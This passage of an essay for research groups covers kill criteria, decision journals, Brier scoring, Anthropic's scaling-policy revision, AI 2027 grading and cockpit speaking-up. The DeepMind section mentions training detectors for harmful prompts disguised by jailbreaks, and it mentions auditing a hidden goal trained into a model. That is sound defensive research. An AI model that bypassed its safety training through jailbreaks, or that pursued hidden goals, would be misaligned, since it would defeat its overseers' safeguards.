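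A miss lowers the chance that the project is good from 30% to about 10%, and a hit raises it to only about 58%. The rule also stops 12 of the 60 good projects. The group has to accept this before it starts, or everyone will argue in month two that their project is one of those 12.

Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much a good suite is worth. Suppose the members would give up 100 person-months of other work to have one, and that a bad suite is worth nothing. Without a kill criterion, the project takes 24 person-months and has a 30% chance of producing a good suite, for an expected gain of 6 person-months. With the criterion, the group uses 8 person-months in the first two months and the other 16 only after a hit, which happens 41.5% of the time, so the average effort falls to 14.6 person-months. The chance of finishing a good suite falls from 30% to 24%, but the expected gain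 rises to 9.4 person-months.

At the end of month two, the group should consider only the remaining 16 person-months of work, because the first 8 have already been used. After a miss, those 16 person-months would bring in an expected value of about 10, so the group should stop. If a good suite were worth more than 156 person-months, carrying on would be right even after a miss, and the rule would be wrong. The group should do this calculation in advance, because by month two its members are likely to convince themselves that the suite is worth far more than they had thought.

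The result depends heavily on the assumption that 25% of bad projects reach the milestone. If developers were so polite that 60% did, a hit would raise the chance that the project is good only to 36%, and a miss would lower it to 18%. Even after a miss, carrying on would be slightly better than stopping, so the check could never change the decision. The group therefore also requires an engineer's time, which developers are less likely to give out of politeness.

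### DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder splits the activity inside a language model into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each part will match an idea a person can recognize. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what goes on inside models, spent much of 2024 on the method.

For much of that time, the team measured how accurately the active parts could reconstruct the model's original activity and how few parts this took. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that these numbers were hard to interpret. A perfect reconstruction would be wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. Nanda says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

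A useless method could have reached this kind of milestone too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later tested the method on artificial data whose true components were known. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the components.

The team made faster progress when it asked what the method could do. It reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. It chose to detect harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The team trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which included unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak. It predicted that a detector built from a few readable parts would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and handle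 unfamiliar prompts better than a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's raw activity.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that the prediction was wrong. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe scored above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A detector that used a single part of the autoencoder could not fit even the training data. Detectors that used about twenty parts did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. The team suspected that its autoencoders had seen too few real conversations, so it trained them further on chats, but this closed only about half of the gap.

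One result favoured the autoencoders. Their readable parts showed that only the harmless prompts in the training data contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by looking for question marks. The team corrected the data before the final comparison, which probably helped the probe too.

The team found these results disheartening but did not think they justified a change of direction by themselves. Other studies were also discouraging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs had no consistent advantage over simple methods. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote that paper, so it was not fully independent confirmation. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers describe how promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong method to compare them with, and admit that they "really wanted SAEs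 to win". In March 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it was giving basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

Google DeepMind now says it could have progressed much faster in 2024 if it had tested its work on useful tasks, and doubts it could have reached its conclusion with any confidence without such tests. It now checks a milestone by asking whether success would change the researchers' minds about their progress towards the real goal. It also warns against optimizing too hard for the milestone, since a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could get a perfect score and miss every strategic lie. The team now aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks before looking for a useful task to test its work on.

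The team's accounts don't mention a date or a result that would have ended the work. If the team had set both at the start of 2024, it might have reached its decision months earlier. But a strict rule based on this one test would have been risky. Smith and colleagues came to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the probe at this task, so a good method might well have failed it. The method has also proved useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model.

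For these reasons, the team cut back the work without abandoning the method. It said it might return if researchers made significant progress on the method's main flaws, or if it found a particularly important and tractable question. Writing a restart condition like this next to a kill criterion may make stopping easier to accept.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contained something close to a kill criterion for the whole company. It tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train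 or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

This pledge was never quite unconditional, though many people understood it that way. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

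Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise to pause. The table compares this version with the previous one, based on both texts and on Williams and Freund's account of the escape clause.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic won't train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophic harm | Anthropic will delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if every close competitor has strong safeguards and it must catch up with them |
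| Competitors are less careful | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | Anthropic keeps the safeguards it can manage alone and recommends stronger ones to the whole industry |
| Models begin to automate AI research | Anthropic must argue in writing that it has made the risk acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic promises safety projects and reports once a model can compress two years of AI progress into one |
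| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that are not binding |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of security. It also found the thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available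 before the trials ended.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says the main reason for it was to correct flaws in the design. The old policy worked well when its demands were specific and close at hand. It got busy departments to cooperate on blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like it. The next level's demands were vague and daunting, and the urgency disappeared. He also thought the policy was distorting Anthropic's assessment of risk. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a model had crossed a high threshold could have led to enormous costs or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

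Any kill criterion with a severe consequence can have the same effect, because people who dread the consequence will be tempted to misread the measurement. Having an outsider check the measurement helps. A milder consequence may also help. For example, Williams and Freund propose that Anthropic require its board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability.

The critics mostly object that people had relied on the promise. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some no longer trust safety commitments from any AI company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is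 responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he objects to treating a policy as sacred because that makes people afraid to admit mistakes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said he had never believed in the policy and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was willing to, but first wanted to see where he had said so in advance.

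Williams and Freund at first criticised Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge, then became more favourable. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

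Anthropic later restored some of the language but not the commitment. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases that its other promises don't cover, but it doesn't specify what result would trigger a pause or who would check for it.

### When a revision is learning and when it is evasion

A group sometimes needs to change a rule that no longer makes sense, but if it changes its rules freely, they stop constraining it. A revision is more likely to reflect learning if it responds to a fact that the rule's writers could not have known. By this test, Anthropic's change was partly learning. Anthropic began applying its third level of safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Karnofsky wrote that nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that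 the risk was high. Few people in 2023 expected the uncertainty to last that long.

The other reasons were less new. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes Anthropic blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But people already worried in 2023 that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and METR's original proposal for such policies discussed that risk. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. To that extent, Anthropic was correcting a promise it should have worded differently from the start.

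A revision also looks worse the closer it comes to the moment when the rule would apply. Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the higher thresholds, though its leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching them within two years. An earlier change, in May 2025, is harder to defend. Anthropic removed theft by sophisticated insiders from what its third level of security had to prevent, in the same month that it put that level into force. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not affect the risk much. That may be correct, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the requirement for that reason or because it was about to miss it.

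A revision that suits the people making it needs stronger evidence than one that goes against their interests. The DeepMind researchers reached an unwelcome conclusion, that they had overrated a method on which they had spent much of a year. By contrast, Anthropic's conclusion freed it from an obligation that might have halted its business. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. This gives people outside the management a say, which the experiments on fresh decision-makers support, but the people proposing the changes still have a great deal to lose from a pause.

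The biggest weakness of version 3.0 is the lack of a binding promise to stop in the most likely case, where several companies are close together and some are careless. Williams and Freund are probably right that honesty was the best choice left in 2026, but that does not excuse Anthropic for letting people rely on a stronger promise for more than two years.

The twelve researchers write their rule for revisions before they start. Anyone can propose a change to the criterion until the end of week four. After that, the checker may grant one extension of up to two weeks, but only if a new fact makes the result uninformative. If both developers suspend all outside testing to deal with a security breach, a miss would be weak evidence about the suite, so the checker should grant the extension. If the developers need two more weeks because the suite is hard to install, she should refuse, since the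 premortem predicted that failure.

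## Recording decisions and scoring forecasts

A kill criterion records only what would make the twelve researchers stop. Within a few months, they will probably misremember why they started and how sure they were. They can prevent this by keeping a decision journal, in which they write down their reasons, alternatives and forecasts on the day they decide.

### Why people should write the entry beforehand

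People who learn how something turned out tend to think they expected it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, then to recall those estimates after the trips. Most remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened. In 2004, Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of the bias and found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

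The group knew that the evaluation suite would probably fail and had reasons to start anyway. If developers ignore the suite, several members will sincerely remember having doubted it and will conclude that the group made an obvious mistake. They can judge the group's reasons fairly only if they can reread them.

Numerical probabilities also prevent misunderstandings. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) quotes a colleague at Open Philanthropy (a large funder now called Coefficient Giving) who pointed out that a milestone that "seems likely" could have a 55% or 90% chance of happening.

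There is little direct evidence that keeping a decision journal improves later decisions. The case for it rests on research into hindsight bias and forecasting.

### A journal entry for the evaluation suite

Suppose the group decides on 1 March 2027. The project lead writes this entry the same day, in about half an hour.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Four people work on the suite for two months, and for another four only if developers meet the kill criterion. |
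| Options | Commit to all six months (expected gain of 6 person-months). Commit to two months, then check (9.4). Start the second-best project now (0, the baseline). |
| Reasons for | Developers' safety reports leave out several dangers that the suite covers. A bad project will probably miss the milestone at the end of April. |
| Main reason against | No developer has offered any time to run the suite. |
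| State of mind | Tired after weeks of argument. Another group announced a similar project on Thursday, and everyone wanted to get started. Two members agreed without sounding convinced. |

The entry ends with three forecasts.

| Forecast | Probability | Date | How the group resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside engineer can install the crude version in under an hour | 80% | 26 March 2027 | The checker asks an engineer at her own organization to try, and times it. |
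| Two developers have run the crude version on their own models, and one has named an engineer to work on the full suite | 42% | 30 April 2027 | The checker asks both developers to confirm it in writing. |
| At least two developers are using the full suite | 24% | 1 March 2028 | A member who didn't build the suite counts the developers who confirm that they have run it in the past six months. |

Members write down their probabilities before hearing anyone else's, and the entry gives the medians. The last figure allows for the chance that the kill criterion will stop a good project. The entry uses calendar dates, as Open Philanthropy's forecasting form recommends, so nobody can argue later about when "in a year" began.

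After many entries, the line about state of mind might show that the group chooses badly when it is tired or has just heard about a rival. One entry can't show that, but it can remind people that a rival's announcement was part of why they stopped deliberating.

### The Brier score

When a forecast comes due, the group can score it. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

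Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to each event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The 80% forecast that the outside engineer can install the crude version in an hour scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if she can and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if she can't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

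Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. If she says 95% about the same events, her average worsens to about 0.18.

The score has three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty

- **Miscalibration** is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.
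- **Resolution** measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. It is the average squared gap between how often events happened at each stated probability and how often they happened overall.
- **Base uncertainty** is b × (1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened. It depends on the questions and not on the forecaster.

Suppose someone makes ten forecasts at 80%, of which seven come true, and ten at 20%, of which three come true. The forecasts in each group are off by 10 points, so miscalibration is 0.1², or 0.01. Half of all the events happened, and each group's rate differs from that by 20 points, so resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. Base uncertainty is 0.25, so the score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25, or 0.22.

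A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Someone who gives each of a hundred fair coins a 50% chance of landing heads is calibrated, but their forecasts have no resolution, meaning they don't distinguish the coins that will land heads from those that will land tails.

Brier scores are comparable only when they come from the same questions, because the questions affect the score. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports that its author placed 17th out of 378 in one contest with a score of 0.23, but 138th out of 2,087 in another with a better score of 0.21.

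### Forecasts at two grantmakers

Open Philanthropy invited its staff to add forecasts to the documents in which they recommended grants. One gave a 70% chance that a charity would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts and had scored 743 of them as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217. Prieto broke it down in a talk, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022):

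0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

The staff were so well calibrated that perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.213. But they had little ability to tell which events would happen. Their resolution, which measures this ability, was low compared with the possible 0.25. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspected that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, whereas resolution takes research. Most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes, and Prieto wasn't sure that better ones would be worth the extra time.

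The clearest exception to the good calibration was overconfidence above 90%, where only five of eight forecasts came true. Someone who is right 95% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of missing three or more out of eight, so the overconfidence is probably real. But eight forecasts are too few to measure its size. By Prieto's method, the true rate at which such forecasts come true could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 83%. Some larger groups of forecasts also suggest overconfidence. Events that staff put at 10–20% happened 24% of the time, and events they put at 70–80% happened 69% of the time.

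All these results may overstate accuracy, because the person who made a forecast usually scored it too. That person knew the grantee and could find out what had happened, but could also choose easy questions or resolve doubtful cases in their own favour without noticing. Staff had not yet scored another 487 overdue forecasts, and they left 115 without a verdict, partly because the wording was too vague. Prieto said in his talk that accuracy didn't seem to be improving over time.

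The charity evaluator GiveWell found something similar in its own forecasts. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved. GiveWell's researchers were slightly too sure both that likely events would happen and that unlikely ones wouldn't. Events they gave a 10–20% chance had an average forecast of 17%, but 25% of them happened.

GiveWell thought it learned more from the forecasts it couldn't resolve than from those it could. In January 2022 it made a grant for chlorine dispensers and gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, it would estimate the programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By then it had too little new data to update the estimate. Researchers had often been too optimistic about timelines, both GiveWell's and those of the groups it funds. A research group could well discover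 the same about its own timelines without calculating a Brier score.

GiveWell has since moved closer to forecasts that affect its decisions. In March 2025 it paid the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. $72,000 to predict US spending on foreign aid, which could change where GiveWell's own money is most needed. It has also started to publish reviews that compare the results of whole grants with what it first expected, usually two or three years after making them. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* needed a correction 12 days after publication, when staff found an error in one of the impact estimates.

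### How many forecasts a group needs

A group needs a surprisingly large number of 80% forecasts to find out whether they come true 80% of the time. The margins of error below are the usual 95% ones, rounded.

| Resolved forecasts at 80% | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25 percentage points |
| 25 | 16 points |
| 60 | 10 points |
| 250 | 5 points |

About 60 forecasts at one confidence level are enough for a rough estimate of how often forecasts at that level come true. The group would need about 140 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that someone's 80% forecasts come true only 70% of the time.

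A strategist who makes ten forecasts a quarter, spread over five levels of confidence, would take more than seven years to collect 60 at each level. She can get a cruder answer sooner by pooling all her forecasts. She restates each one in terms of the likelier outcome, so that a 20% chance of success becomes an 80% chance of failure, and then compares her average confidence with how often she was right. Collecting 100 forecasts would take two and a half years and give a margin of error of 8 or 9 points.

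The twelve researchers should forecast many unrelated things, such as hiring, deadlines, experiments and other organizations' releases. They can't save much time by all forecasting the same events. If developers turn out to dislike outside tests, for example, all twelve will be wrong for the same reason, so their forecasts will give little more evidence than one person's.

### What forecasting tournaments showed

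People can learn to forecast better, although Open Philanthropy's staff did not seem to improve with practice alone. The strongest evidence comes from a tournament on world politics and economics that the US intelligence agencies' research arm ran from 2011 to 2015. Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. They report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) that both training and teamwork improved calibration and resolution.

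Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the tournament's four years. Philip Tetlock, who led the project with Mellers, reports in *Superforecasting* (2015) that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. The organizers then put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, where these "superforecasters" became about 50% more accurate. That last gain is harder to interpret because the organizers had both selected them for their talent and given them talented colleagues.

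A 10% improvement is worth having but small in absolute terms. It would lower untrained volunteers' first-year score from about 0.21 to about 0.19.

Atanasov and colleagues (2020) analyzed more than 400,000 forecasts to see how the volunteers revised their estimates. The most accurate forecasters made small changes often, while weaker ones made large changes rarely or kept confirming their first guess. The volunteers chose how often to update, so telling a poor forecaster to update more often may not help.

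Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin found that a better method of combining forecasts accounted for much of the 30% advantage that superforecasters are often said to have over intelligence analysts with access to secret information. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

Most of the tournament's questions also resolved within six months. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) could not find a good study of varied forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Superforecasters can do badly on questions about AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%.

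### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has made the most thorough public attempt by an AI safety organization to check its own forecasts. The forecasts come from *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, in which a fictional company automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague story is more likely to be true, but that he and his co-authors thought it valuable to work out the details and offer specific hypotheses.

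The AI Futures Project writes a detailed scenario, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it, and then adjusts its forecast by how much faster or slower events are moving. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the results for the first year.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
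| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

For each measure, the authors estimated a "pace of progress", where 0.5 means that progress is half as fast as in the scenario. They averaged the results by category and got about 65%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the category average because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than AI's abilities. That argument is reasonable, but choosing the method in April 2025 would have left them less discretion in scoring the predictions.

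Some individual scores depended on similar choices, such as which curve to use for comparison. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one curve from the authors' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The estimate of how much AI speeds up research scored worst. In a reply on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, one of the authors explained that most of the low score came from a change to the starting point. They had made the estimate before seeing a randomized trial by METR in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. After seeing it, they decided that AI's effect in early 2025 had been smaller than they thought.

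The authors graded the qualitative claims differently, quoting each passage of the scenario and commenting on it. They judged most of the claims to be on pace. AI agents struggled to find wide use in 2025, as the scenario described. But the scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the real lead appeared to be two months at most. The authors also conceded that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they wrote it.

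These verdicts are weaker evidence than the numbers because the forecasters graded themselves and phrases such as "frequently updated" are open to interpretation. One reader would have given that passage a B or B-minus because it didn't specify how often. Another, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned (has the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong.

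The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put the pace at 70% to 90%. It is hard to tell how much of the increase reflects faster progress, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been among the clearest misses. It was open about this change and its new errors. A survey showed no rise in how much the public cared about AI, and China had not merged its AI projects into the national effort that the scenario described.

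### What the AI Futures Project changed

The AI Futures Project had started to revise its views before it graded anything. *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario did. In the first of several planned quarterly updates, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August he had moved it to November 2027. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways of forecasting the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. The grading itself changed Kokotajlo's forecast by only one month, because its result agreed with those of the other methods. The team also discovered that its members had been answering different questions. Some had tried to allow for governments slowing AI down, and others had not.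 The team agreed to forecast what would happen if progress went as fast as was technically feasible.

All the methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%. If METR is right, a 4% forecast scores 0.92, almost the worst possible.

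METR's estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up. Still, all the authors now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to replace its human researchers with AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. They looked for the flaw in their model and reached no firm conclusion, but they knew that it had failed, and by how much, because they had published probabilities.

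In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance for 2027 below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting and that many should have changed their forecasts months earlier. The tournament evidence partly supports him, since the best forecasters rarely needed one large correction.

### Forecasts that teach a group little

Some forecasts are too vague to score. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate "reliable" is. Another, from 1972, that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, is easy to check. A group can test its wording by asking someone outside the project to describe a result that would be hard to score, then rewriting the forecast to cover it. Vague wording also produces half-successes. The investor-run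 State of AI Report graded ten of its 2025 predictions as two hits, three misses and five "partials".

Easy questions are hard to notice because they improve the score. If the researchers forecast a 98% chance that they will still have an office in June, they will be right and learn nothing. To catch this, somebody works out a simple baseline forecast before scoring, such as last year's rate or no change, and the group checks whether it did any better.

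Many important outcomes become known too late for forecasters to learn from them before their next decisions. By the time the group knows whether its suite made any model safer, it will have chosen several more projects. The group can forecast earlier signs, such as whether a developer names an engineer, but these may not measure what people disagree about. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, because one thinks benchmarks are less informative. Scoring their benchmark forecasts would not settle that disagreement.

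The most common waste is probably forecasts that nobody uses. Prieto said in his talk that some Open Philanthropy staff saw little value in writing forecasts unconnected to decisions. He also worried that people who choose and score their own questions would start aiming for a good score, and he wondered whether staff should forecast less about grant details and more about strategy. Brier scores weight every question equally, so a good score can hide one disastrous error among fifty correct forecasts about hiring.

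The researchers can avoid this by writing next to each forecast what they would do differently if it failed. Whether the project continues already depends on the 30 April forecast. If the outside engineer can't install the crude version by 26 March, two of the four builders will stop writing new tests and work on installation until she can. The researchers can't think of anything they would change if the March 2028 forecast failed, but they keep it because it is the only one of the three about whether developers will use the finished suite.

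## Getting people to speak up

A written forecast can record a doubt, but someone may still have to press it on the person in charge while there is time to act. On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 ran out of fuel even though its crew had accurate fuel gauges and talked about the readings several times.

### United Airlines flight 173

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) describes a DC-8 that was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board when its landing gear dropped with a thump and the cockpit lights failed to confirm that all the wheels had locked. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The engines then stopped, and the aircraft crashed in a wooded suburb, killing ten people.

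AVweb's *Close-Up* reprints the report with the time of each remark in the cockpit. The last column below shows how many minutes the fuel would last at 220 pounds a minute, the investigators' estimate of the burn rate.

| Time | Fuel (pounds) | What the crew said | Flying time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:49–17:50 | 5,000 | The first officer asks how much fuel is left, and the captain says "Five." The captain then plans on another fifteen minutes. The flight engineer answers that this will "really run us low on fuel here". | 23 minutes |
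| 17:57 | 4,000 | The first officer asks again. The captain sends the engineer to see how the cabin is getting on. | 18 minutes |
| 18:02 | 3,000 | The engineer says they have "about three on the fuel and that's it". The captain replies with instructions for after touchdown. | 14 minutes |

At about 18:07, just as the captain decided to land, the first officer told him they were losing an engine. The captain asked why, and the first officer said, "Fuel." The plane crashed eight minutes later.

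The crew had finished every check in the manual long before then, and the investigators concluded that the plane could have landed safely within 30 to 40 minutes of the malfunction. Nobody had the job of watching the fuel. The first officer and the engineer mentioned the quantity several times but never said how many minutes it would last, so the preoccupied captain had to work that out himself.

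The investigators did not settle whether the two men understood the danger and failed to convey it, or did not fully understand it. They believed a crew who understood would have talked about time. AVweb's sidebar on the accident states more definitely that the first officer knew the fuel was low but did not express his concern convincingly. The difference is important because assertiveness training helps only people who have already seen the problem.

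The NTSB recommended that airlines teach captains "participative management" and teach the rest of the cockpit crew assertiveness.

### Crew resource management

Crew resource management trains crews to use everyone's information, including junior members' objections to a captain. It grew out of this accident and others in which captains had treated their crews as underlings who should speak only when spoken to. NASA, which researches aviation as well as space, had been studying how crews share work and information, and held a workshop for airlines in 1979. United was one of the first airlines to adopt the training.

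Many pilots disliked crew resource management training. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) describes early courses with games that had nothing to do with flying, which pilots dismissed as charm school. After a second NASA workshop in 1986, the courses dealt more with aviation, but pilots still complained of psychobabble and especially hated the word "synergy". Airlines later extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff, and then built it into checklists and technical training. By then, the only purpose some pilots could give for the training was to make them work together better.

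Helmreich and his co-authors wanted crew training to return to its original purpose of dealing with errors. They proposed teaching crews to avoid errors, to catch the ones they make, and to limit the damage from the rest. On flight 173, the captain could have avoided the error by setting a latest time to start the approach. A crew member assigned to call out that time could have caught the error. Once the first engine failed, the crew could do little but limit the damage.

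The training usually combines classroom lessons on communication, workload and leadership with simulator practice and a discussion afterwards. AVweb's sidebar cites a 1989 United flight as evidence of its value. An engine failure destroyed the aircraft's hydraulic systems, and the crew worked with an off-duty captain travelling as a passenger to reach the runway at Sioux City, Iowa. More than 100 people died, but almost 200 survived. The case is impressive, though nobody can know how an untrained crew would have done.

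### What to say

Junior people tend to hint when they want something changed. The psychologists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu ranked the ways pilots ask for a change of course, and found that captains favoured commands while first officers favoured hints, which are the easiest to miss. The table uses invented wording to apply their ranking to flight 173 and the evaluation suite.

| Level | To the captain | To a research director |
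|---|---|---|
| Hint | "We're at three thousand pounds." | "Friday is quite soon." |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to land soon." | "I'd be happier with the week after." |
| Query | "When do you want to start the approach?" | "Has anyone outside the group installed it yet?" |
| Suggestion | "Let's turn towards the airport." | "Let's have someone outside test it first." |
| Obligation | "We need to land within ten minutes." | "We need a successful outside test before we send it." |
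| Directive | "Turn to the airport now." | "Don't send it on Friday." |

In graded assertion, a speaker moves down the table until the listener responds. A speaker with plenty of time can start with a query, which avoids embarrassing the listener, but one with only fourteen minutes of fuel left should start near the bottom.

Hospitals use short scripts for speaking up, the best known of which is CUS. The *CUS Tool* (2017), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives it as three sentences: "I am Concerned! I am Uncomfortable! This is a Safety Issue!" The speaker states the concern, then explains why they are uncomfortable and, if that doesn't resolve the conflict, how the matter affects safety. If nobody acknowledges the safety issue, the speaker notifies a supervisor.

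In ARCC, a gentler script, the speaker asks a question, requests a change, states a concern and uses the chain of command (Society of Hospital Medicine, 2025). A script from the insurer MedPro Group suits longer conversations better. The speaker opens the discussion, states the concern, describes the problem, offers a solution and obtains agreement. The last step is easy to forget, but it prevents a vague "okay" like the captain's from ending the matter.

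Three other procedures concern what happens between the speaker and the listener:

- **The two-challenge rule.** A person whose concern gets no adequate answer must raise it a second time. The listener must acknowledge it. If the danger remains, the speaker goes to a supervisor or takes other strong action. In some cockpits, a captain who fails to respond to two challenges loses control of the aircraft to the first officer.
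- **Read-back.** The listener repeats the message and the speaker confirms or corrects it. Pilots do this with instructions from air traffic control. It shows that the listener has heard the message, though not that they agree with it.
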